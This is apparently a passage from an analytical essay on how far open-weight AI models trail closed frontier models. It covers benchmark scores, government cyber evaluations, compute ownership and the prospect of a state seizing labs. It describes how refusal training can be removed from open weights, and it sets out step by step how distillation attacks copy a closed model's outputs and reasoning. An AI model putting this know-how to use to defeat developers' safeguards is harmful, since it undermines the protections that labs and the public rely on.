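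Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Choosing one index and one period can easily produce a trend. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), the founder of an AI company, did this half in jest in *Prediction*, fitting a line through the shrinking lag on a popular index and projecting that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index from the same publisher. Dborin had already doubted the projection. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months, and much of the models' overall improvement had come in coding.

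The top score on Epoch's index has also risen since May. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October), and Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, November). Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Fable 5.1 on a different index. If they were also level on Epoch's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro would trail Fable 5.2 by 8 points, the same gap as in May. This is only a rough check, because the two indexes use different tests.

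Lags can be longer on unusual tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from September 2026 in which models reasoned about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in 10 months, and open-weight models were about 7 months behind. The lag may be longer partly because few developers had probably trained their models specifically for that task.

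### Why estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro disagree

DeepSeek released the open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. CAISI tested it the same month and put it about 8 months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI also looked at DeepSeek's published benchmark scores, which, taken at face value, made V4 Pro about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old.

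CAISI's own scores show how the choice of tests can produce this range. The figures are percentages, and the maths row averages three contests:

| Test | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-style science problems | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Maths contests | Advanced school mathematics | 96 | 94 | 98 |
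| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Security challenges | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 Pro matches or slightly beats Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, but trails it by 14 to 17 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the security challenges. An evaluator who used only the science and mathematics tests would conclude that DeepSeek had nearly caught up. However, all three models score close to the maximum on several of those tests, which makes a gap hard to detect.

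PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set that CAISI used are also private. When tasks are public, developers can train models on similar ones, and the answers may end up in the training data, so a model's public score can rise faster than its general ability. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public ones, and warns that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too low. Private tests can't explain the whole disagreement over V4 Pro, however, because it also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

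CAISI had found a similar split in late 2025 with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93 percent on one maths contest, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5. On a set of security challenges, Kimi scored 40 percent, while GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent and Opus 4, which was more than five months older than Kimi, scored 47 percent.

The estimated lag also depends on scoring. On CAISI's ability scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, these scores imply a chance of about 76 percent for Opus 4.6 and 93 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI gave equal weight to five areas: security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In the V4 Pro evaluation, security and abstract reasoning each had only one test, so the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles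 used for abstract reasoning counted as much as the three maths contests combined. V4 Pro was weak in both single-test areas, so weighting all nine tests equally would probably have produced a shorter lag.

CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which is good evidence that it didn't pick ones DeepSeek would fail, but that doesn't settle whether it was right to weight the five areas equally. The method also assumes that a single ability explains performance on every task, which fits badly when a model is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at security. Outsiders can't examine the private tests, one of which CAISI wrote. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's security score from only part of the test.

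CAISI, the evaluator, may have an incentive to find Chinese models further behind. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and now has a new name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include assessing rivals' systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. But DeepSeek has at least as strong a reason to report a small gap, and CAISI ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check for errors.

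DeepSeek's estimate may be about right for answering science and maths questions. CAISI's is the better guide to long software tasks and security work, where a government would have more reason to worry about the lag.

CAISI's later figures aren't strictly comparable with this one. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The July assessment left out the abstract puzzles, one of the areas in which V4 Pro had done worst, so some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from 8 months to 6 may come from the change of tests.

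Z.ai again rated its model more highly than CAISI did. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Small choices in how a test is run can also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the maths contests and noted that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

### Tests of cyber capability

A government worried about national security has more reason to care about a model's hacking ability than about its results in mathematics contests. Aschenbrenner thought an attack on critical systems by a model acting on its own was one of the events that would bring on a government takeover. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their systems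 before an open-weight model catches up.

AISI first used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. A technically minded beginner could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at every task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, a lag of 4 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was 5 months older.

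AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model 7 months older that was not itself at the frontier. AISI therefore estimates that the best open-weight model is 4 to 7 months behind. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

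AISI says the network results are weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model might also stop partway because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the step count doesn't distinguish the two. Even so, the longer lag on the longer task fits what CAISI found with PortBench. If open-weight models are generally weaker at sustained work, a lag measured on short questions will understate their lag on tasks such as running a cyber campaign or doing AI research.

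The comparison may understate what open-weight models can do in practice. AISI didn't try to get the most out of them, and it gave each model the same allowance of tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), even though open-weight models are much cheaper per token. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so $85 would buy about 70 attempts with V4 Pro. The extra attempts would help where the model sometimes succeeds, but not where it always gets stuck at the same step.

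CAISI agreed with AISI on GLM-5.2, judging its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of 4 months. CAISI estimated the model's overall lag at 6 months, so cyber was a relative strength, unlike with V4 Pro. Cyber capability does not always spread more slowly than other abilities, and a model's overall lag can overstate or understate its lag in a particular ability.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the same 32-step network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32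 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result on that test, control of the target, while the leading models achieved it on about 20 of 41 flaws.

The institutes did not estimate Kimi K3's lag in months, and their overall cyber score for it has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench. Raschka's general measure put Kimi K3 95 days behind the frontier at its release, which would make it equal to a closed model from late April, most likely GPT-5.5. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored about 41 percent on ExploitBench, well above Kimi K3. A model can therefore be three months behind in general capability and further behind at hacking.

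Averages can also obscure a first success, such as the one complete run in ten. An attacker can try repeatedly, so for anyone who wants to keep a capability scarce, the day a trailing model first succeeds may matter more than the day it succeeds reliably. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes GPT-5.5 as the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated network attacks, soon after Claude Mythos Preview. Both models appeared in April, and an open-weight model completed an attack about three months later. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean that the model could break into a well-defended company.

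Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, but this time it delayed releasing the weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company wanted two weeks for safety evaluations and security work, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part. Z.ai's claim to be competitive with the leading American systems raised the usual doubts. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* considers how such a small model could match them and whether the results are real, and suggests that the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work.

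Epoch's measurement falls between those positions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a version of Epoch's index restricted to cyber tests, matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again since AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months, because the two lags may have been counted differently. AISI counted from one model's release to another's, while Mantell and Stewart describe Epoch's result as the level of closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests counting back from October. GLM-5.3's weights were about seven weeks old by then. If counted back from the release of the weights instead, Epoch's lag would be roughly four and a half to five and a half months, within AISI's range.

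An open-weight model that trails the frontier by this much can still do harm. In a controlled test that Epoch AI published at the end of October, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks used flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues note that Firefox has more than 200 million users.

Safeguards also affect what the lag means for misuse. A closed developer can monitor its users, block dangerous requests and ban people. These measures don't work once someone has the weights, and users can usually remove the training that makes a model refuse. Even without such tampering, GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten ExploitBench tasks in CAISI's tests. CAISI and AISI tested the strongest American models with some of their protections switched off, so the measured lag reflects the models' full abilities.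 A criminal limited to the public version of a closed model may not get real access to those abilities until an open-weight model with them is released.

Hardware still limits who can use the strongest open-weight models. Cyber Security News' *China’s New Zhipu AI Reportedly Matches Claude Mythos in Vulnerability Detection* says that GLM-5.2 runs on standard consumer hardware, but CAISI used data-centre chips to run it. A government, a company or a well-funded criminal group could run it on rented chips. Someone with only a home computer has to wait for smaller models, which Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 match the frontier within a year or less.

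### Mythos Preview and other unreleased models

All these estimates count the lag from when the people measuring it learn of a closed model. Labs have their best models for some time before the public does, and occasionally decide not to release one. Raschka and Epoch both acknowledge that the true lag may therefore be longer.

The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. AISI tested both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and counts the April results among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker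 model.

An index of public models therefore registered this class of model in June, about two months after it existed. That delay can make open-weight models seem closer to the frontier than they are. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo 175 days, or almost six months, behind Fable 5 when Ergo's weights were released. If Mythos Preview would have earned about the same general score as Fable 5, Ergo was nearly eight months behind the first model at that level. Even eight months would understate the lag behind the labs' internal work, since Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it.

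Withholding a model also gives selected defenders months with a capability that the public lacks, which is one benefit a state is supposed to get from seizing a lab. Anthropic arranged this without a takeover. A government could reasonably worry that a company might release such a model publicly next time, but that would be a reason for power over releases, which is much less than command of the lab.

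An average lag can also understate the gap after a sudden jump. Epoch AI's June 2026 review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical gain in finding them was unclear. If open-weight models had been 4 to 7 months behind the old trend and kept improving at the old rate, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview at exploitation, catching up between March and June 2027. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. But GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in April, so whatever produced it was not unique to Anthropic, and developers behind the leader can make such jumps too.

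GLM-5.2 did not match Mythos Preview, despite some headlines. The claim that Cyber Security News relayed was about detecting vulnerabilities in specific tasks. CAISI tested other skills and found a wide gap:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 92.9 |

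The press claim and CAISI's table can both be right, because finding a flaw and building an attack on it are different tasks. Epoch doubted how much Mythos Preview had improved at finding flaws, which also suggests that this was the part of its ability easiest for others to match. The table repeats the pattern seen with DeepSeek V4 Pro, with scores nearly equal on a public science test but almost forty points apart on a private software test.

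Kimi K3 came closer in July but was still well short of the leading models. GLM-5.3 may have come closer still. If Epoch's 6 to 7 months are counted back from October, they start between mid-March and mid-April, around the time Mythos Preview appeared. In that case, we can't tell from the figure whether GLM-5.3 had reached the level before the jump or after it.

An open-weight model has probably caught up in general capability. Raschka's scores put Kimi K3.1 Pro above Fable 5 and level with the later Fable 5.1. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about five months after Fable 5 and seven months after Mythos Preview. But general scores are a poor guide to hacking ability, as Kimi K3 showed, and AISI, CAISI and Epoch have not reported any cyber result in which an open-weight model equals Mythos Preview. On the evidence to early December 2026, Mythos Preview's cyber lead over open-weight models had lasted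 at least until Kimi K3 was tested in July, and may have lasted eight months.

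## How many firms are near the frontier, and which a state could seize

In early December 2026, the best models from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were within four points of one another on a widely cited index. The next developers, China's Moonshot and America's Meta, were about 20 points behind the leader. The diffusion objection's first premise, that many firms are near the frontier, is therefore true only if "near" includes developers this far behind, and that wider group includes several firms that Washington can't seize.

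### Eleven developers on one index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, produces the index by combining nine evaluations into one score. Version 5, which the company launched on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Every score in the table is from version 5, because scores from different versions aren't comparable.

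| Developer | Country | Model | Weights | Score | Date of score (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 65 | November |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 62 | 17 November |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Neon | Closed | 61 | 18 November |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 46 | 27 October |
| Meta | US | Muse Wonder | Closed | 44 | 9 November |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | Open | 33 | 9 November |
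| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Open | 32 | 27 October |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.6 | Closed | – | – |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 | Open | – | – |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | Open | – | – |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 | Open | – | – |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the earlier model 57 points, so OpenAI's score is 62.

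Other measurements show roughly where the last four developers stand. In July xAI, now owned by SpaceX, scored 54 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, when the leader scored 60. On a later version, 4.3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scored 40 and the two leading models scored 53. The Next Web reported that Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Both models must rank below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure, because Kimi was the best open-weight model on that measure on 3 December.

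Meta is hard to place because it has two top models. Meta AI Research's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. The table's 44 points, from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), are for Muse Wonder, and the Full version is probably stronger. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports that the Full version scored 56 on the index before version 5, above GPT-6 Astra's 53 and second only to the 58 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When version 5 came out two weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and a Google model came next with 50. Muse Wonder Full therefore presumably scored 50 or less, which would leave Meta at least 15 points behind Fable 5.2.

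Both Muse Wonder models are closed, although Meta built its reputation in AI on the open-weight Llama series. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and that the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1. A count of open-weight developers could therefore be out of date within a year even if no developer's capabilities changed.

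### How the count depends on the cut-off

With a cut-off of 60 points, three firms are near the frontier, all American. Lowering the cut-off to 45 adds Moonshot, and lowering it to 40 adds Meta. At 30 there are seven firms, not counting xAI and others without a score. The most generous count would include every developer with a model worth comparing. The charts on Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* cover 16 developers, of which eight are American, seven Chinese and one French.

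The right cut-off for counting firms depends on what a government is worried about. If it needs its systems to beat a rival's in a direct contest, only the few developers near the top matter, and the cut-off rises with the frontier. If it is worried that models will help people make biological weapons, the cut-off is the level of ability a model needs to be useful for that. This level stays roughly fixed as models improve, so the number of firms above it tends to grow.

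The count also depends on the date. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model scoring above 50, up from two in early June. Anthropic had 60 points, OpenAI 59, Moonshot 57, xAI 54, and Z.ai and Meta 51 each. A cut-off of 55 would have left three labs, one of them Chinese.

Moonshot is in that group because of Kimi K3, a very large model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), it scored about as well overall as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations.

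Much of the frontier's apparent opening and closing between July and November comes from the change of tests. In October Artificial Analysis put Kimi K3.1 Pro 3 points behind the leading model on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one, although the models were the same. Some of the shift is real, since the top score on version 5 rose from 58 to 65 within a few weeks of its launch.

About 60 percent of version 5 uses private tasks or answers, on which open-weight models tend to do worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because the office-work test on which Kimi K3 did so well is also private. How close Moonshot is to the frontier also seems to depend on the kind of task. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model, 67 percent, on a test of complex command-line work. But it scored 34 percent on scientific research tasks, compared with 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and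 37 percent on a set of very hard exam questions, compared with 68 percent for Opus 5.5.

Epoch AI's index from May 2026 gives each score an uncertainty range, which offers another way to draw the line:

| Developer | Model | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
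| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |

Overlap between ranges is too generous a standard for calling companies level. The four American companies' ranges overlap, but Moonshot's and Z.ai's also overlap with OpenAI's, so by that standard all six would be level. Every range extends at least about twice as far above the score as below it, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is common to all the models. If the true scores are higher than estimated, they are probably higher for all of them, and the order would stay much the same.

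### Who has the compute

Computing power is spread even more unevenly than capability. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Google owned the most, thanks to chips it designs itself. Epoch estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American owners, and that their share has been falling. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, so they may use more computing power than they own.

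The labs with the best models mostly don't own their chips either. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI's total compute was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic's was probably over 1 million. Google's and Meta's labs are harder to assess. Their parent companies own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI points out in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* that Google rents much of its share to other firms or uses it for other purposes.

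A government that seized Anthropic would get its weights and perhaps its staff, but the chips would still belong to Amazon and Google. The government would have to keep renting them or take control of the data centres too. Epoch thinks that most of the world's AI compute doesn't go to frontier labs. Another American company could therefore rent or reassign enough chips to enter the field after a takeover, especially if it hired researchers who had left the seized labs.

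The gap with China also appears in spending. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Most of a lab's compute spending goes on experiments, so a lab with few chips has trouble discovering new methods as well as training large models. Epoch concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully compensate through efficiency, and thinks the capability gap between the US and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It admits that the evidence is limited.

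If that is right, the number of firms competing for the lead will depend on who can pay for chips, and nearly all of those firms are American. But compute doesn't exactly determine how firms rank. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, xAI used seven or eight times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of GPT-5's computation and reached 148, but almost six months after GPT-5 appeared. Getting close to a level another firm has already reached seems to take much less computation than getting there first.

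Compute also affects how well a finished model performs. Users can set how much effort a model puts into a problem, and more effort takes more computation. GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at its highest setting and 43 at its lowest, which is below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46. Opus 5.5 goes from 35 to 58, at ten times the cost per task. The leaders' scores in the table therefore require a lot of chip time. A state that seized the best model but had too few chips to run it at high effort on many tasks at once would lose much of the model's advantage.

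### What would remain outside US control

Six of the eleven developers in the table are American, four are Chinese and one is French. The US government could put all six American companies under one order. Google is the most complicated case, because Google DeepMind has its head office in London and the British government would have some say over what happened there. The US government has no comparable authority over Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

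Suppose Washington had taken over some of these companies in early December 2026. The version 5 scores give the best model that would have remained outside its control:

| Companies taken over | Best model left outside | Score | Points behind Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 3 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Kimi K3.1 Pro, or possibly Muse Wonder Full | 46–50 | 15–19 |
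| Every US developer | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 |

Taking over Anthropic alone would have given the government almost no exclusivity. OpenAI and Google both released models in the same month as Fable 5.2, and Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If a takeover had disrupted Anthropic's work for even a couple of months, the government would probably have owned the third-best lab.

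If the government had controlled all three leaders, its models would have had a real lead over everyone else's. But that lead would have been fragile, because Meta, xAI and Amazon would still have been free to compete. Meta and Amazon are among the five largest owners of AI compute, and Epoch AI notes that before xAI joined SpaceX, it owned most of the chips it used. All three could also have hired people who didn't want to work for a government project.

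Extending the takeover to every American developer would have widened the gap by at most 4 points. It would mainly have stopped those companies from catching up later. The government also could not have withdrawn Ergo, because anyone could already download its weights.

Index points don't convert neatly into months, but release dates give a minimum lag. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57, came out on 3 September. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, on 4 November. On this index, Moonshot was at least two months behind at release and at least three by early December, or more if an earlier closed model had already passed 46. Raschka's figure of 93 days on 3 December is close to that minimum. DeepSeek and Z.ai were further behind, scoring below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, which scored 36.

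The same exercise in July would have gone much worse for the US government. On the version of the index then in use, the third-best lab was Moonshot, a Chinese company, so the government could not have taken over the top three. Even if it had seized every American developer, Moonshot's Kimi K3 would have been only 3 points behind the government's best model. A government that plans a takeover around today's gap is assuming that the gap will last until the takeover is complete, but these gaps have changed a great deal within four months.

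### Whether the number of firms is an obstacle

A defender of the takeover forecast could reply that the number of firms matters only if there are some the state can't seize. If every firm near the frontier is American, seizing five would be harder than seizing one, but the US government could still take them all.

This is mostly right about exclusivity. The US government already deals with the leading labs as a group, and five of the six American developers in the table signed September's voluntary White House accord. This shows only that the group is small enough for the government to deal with collectively. With a cut-off of 60 points, the government would not have to deal with any foreign firm in a takeover.

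However, each extra domestic firm makes a takeover more expensive and more disruptive. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies that a government could in principle buy or command as a whole. Google's and Meta's labs belong to companies that make most of their money from advertising, and xAI belongs to a rocket company that the government relies on. Officials would have to separate each of these labs, with its chips and staff, from its parent company, or take charge of businesses that have little to do with AGI. They would then have to merge several rival teams or run them side by side, and the project could lose its lead because of the delay.

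With foreign firms, the number matters less than how good the best one is. Once Moonshot has published the weights of a dangerous model, nine more such companies would add little. Having several foreign developers gives some protection against the loss of one, but that protection looked weak in December 2026. Without Moonshot, the best foreign score in the table would have been DeepSeek's 33, and the gap to Fable 5.2 would have grown from 19 points to 32.

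*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November anyway. Sanctions could deprive it of customers and suppliers, but they wouldn't let American officials decide what it trains next.

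The objection therefore requires only one capable developer that the state can't control, rather than many. Its strength depends on how far that developer is behind the frontier. If a government wants to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and small states, it might help more if Moonshot stopped publishing its weights than if the government controlled Meta, xAI and Amazon together, although China would still have Moonshot's models.

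## How capabilities spread from one developer to another

The diffusion objection's third premise is that copying and publication carry capabilities from one developer to the next. Measurements of the lag show how soon others catch up, but not how they do it. It matters which channel spreads the most capability, because a state that ran the labs could immediately stop selling access to their models but couldn't make researchers forget what they know. Theft of weights would be the fastest channel, since the thief gets the whole model at once, but the public accusations against followers mostly concern distillation.

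### From soft targets to copied text

Distillation is older than chatbots. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted a small, cheap network to perform like a large, expensive one. A network that sorts images gives each possible answer a raw score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, so that very small ones become large enough to learn from. These small probabilities show which things the network treats as similar, which a label such as "BMW" does not. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good network assigns "car" a probability close to 1, but it still assigns "garbage truck" a much higher probability than "carrot".

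The large network is the teacher and the small one the student. Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the desired ones. Here the loss has two parts:

L = −w T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ(T) − (1 − w) log q_c(1)

In the first part, pᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i and qᵢ(T) is the student's, both at temperature T. This part penalises the student for departing from the teacher's whole set of probabilities. The second part penalises the student for giving the correct answer, c, a low probability at the normal temperature. The weight w sets how much each part counts, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with most of the weight on the first part. The factor T² keeps high temperatures from weakening the first part's effect on training.

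On a test of handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 errors and a small student network trained normally made 146. The student made 74 when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one setting, the student recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, although its only information about what a 3 looks like came from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to 3 for images of other digits.

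A competitor can't do this with a commercial chatbot. A language model calculates a probability for every token it might write next, but the service picks one and returns it as text. The copier sees only the pick, and trains on a simpler loss:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the teacher's t-th token. The student learns to give a high probability to the text that the teacher happened to write, but learns nothing directly about the alternatives. For this reason, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the modern practice as training on synthetic data rather than distillation. A copier can make up for some of the missing information by training on more of the teacher's text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate the probability it gives to every possible next token, so in this respect it is a better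 teacher than a closed model.

A developer that wants to copy a closed model's skill goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes prompts that exercise the skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. The request looks innocent until variants of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.
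2. It collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. Closed labs usually hide the reasoning, so copiers ask the model to write out how it might have reached a finished answer.
3. It throws away the bad answers, often with a strong model as the judge.
4. It trains its own model on the rest, using the simpler loss above.
5. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error.

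*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the last step in detail. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a simple program checks them, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution. Each answer's reward rᵢ becomes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the right answers get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the right ones more likely. DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero started from the company's own base model and used only this method. Its score on AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The training took 10,400 rounds of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers.

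The model had to write all of those answers itself. A teacher model can supply the questions and grade the answers, but this kind of reinforcement learning has to train the student model on its own correct and incorrect attempts. Interconnects notes that generating those attempts takes most of the compute, so a developer with few chips can't avoid that computation by querying someone else's model.

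### What distillation gains, and where it fails

DeepSeek also tested copying. It took smaller open-weight models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family, and trained them on answers written by R1, without any further reinforcement learning. Epoch AI gives the scores by size, in percent:

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH (contest problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
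| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

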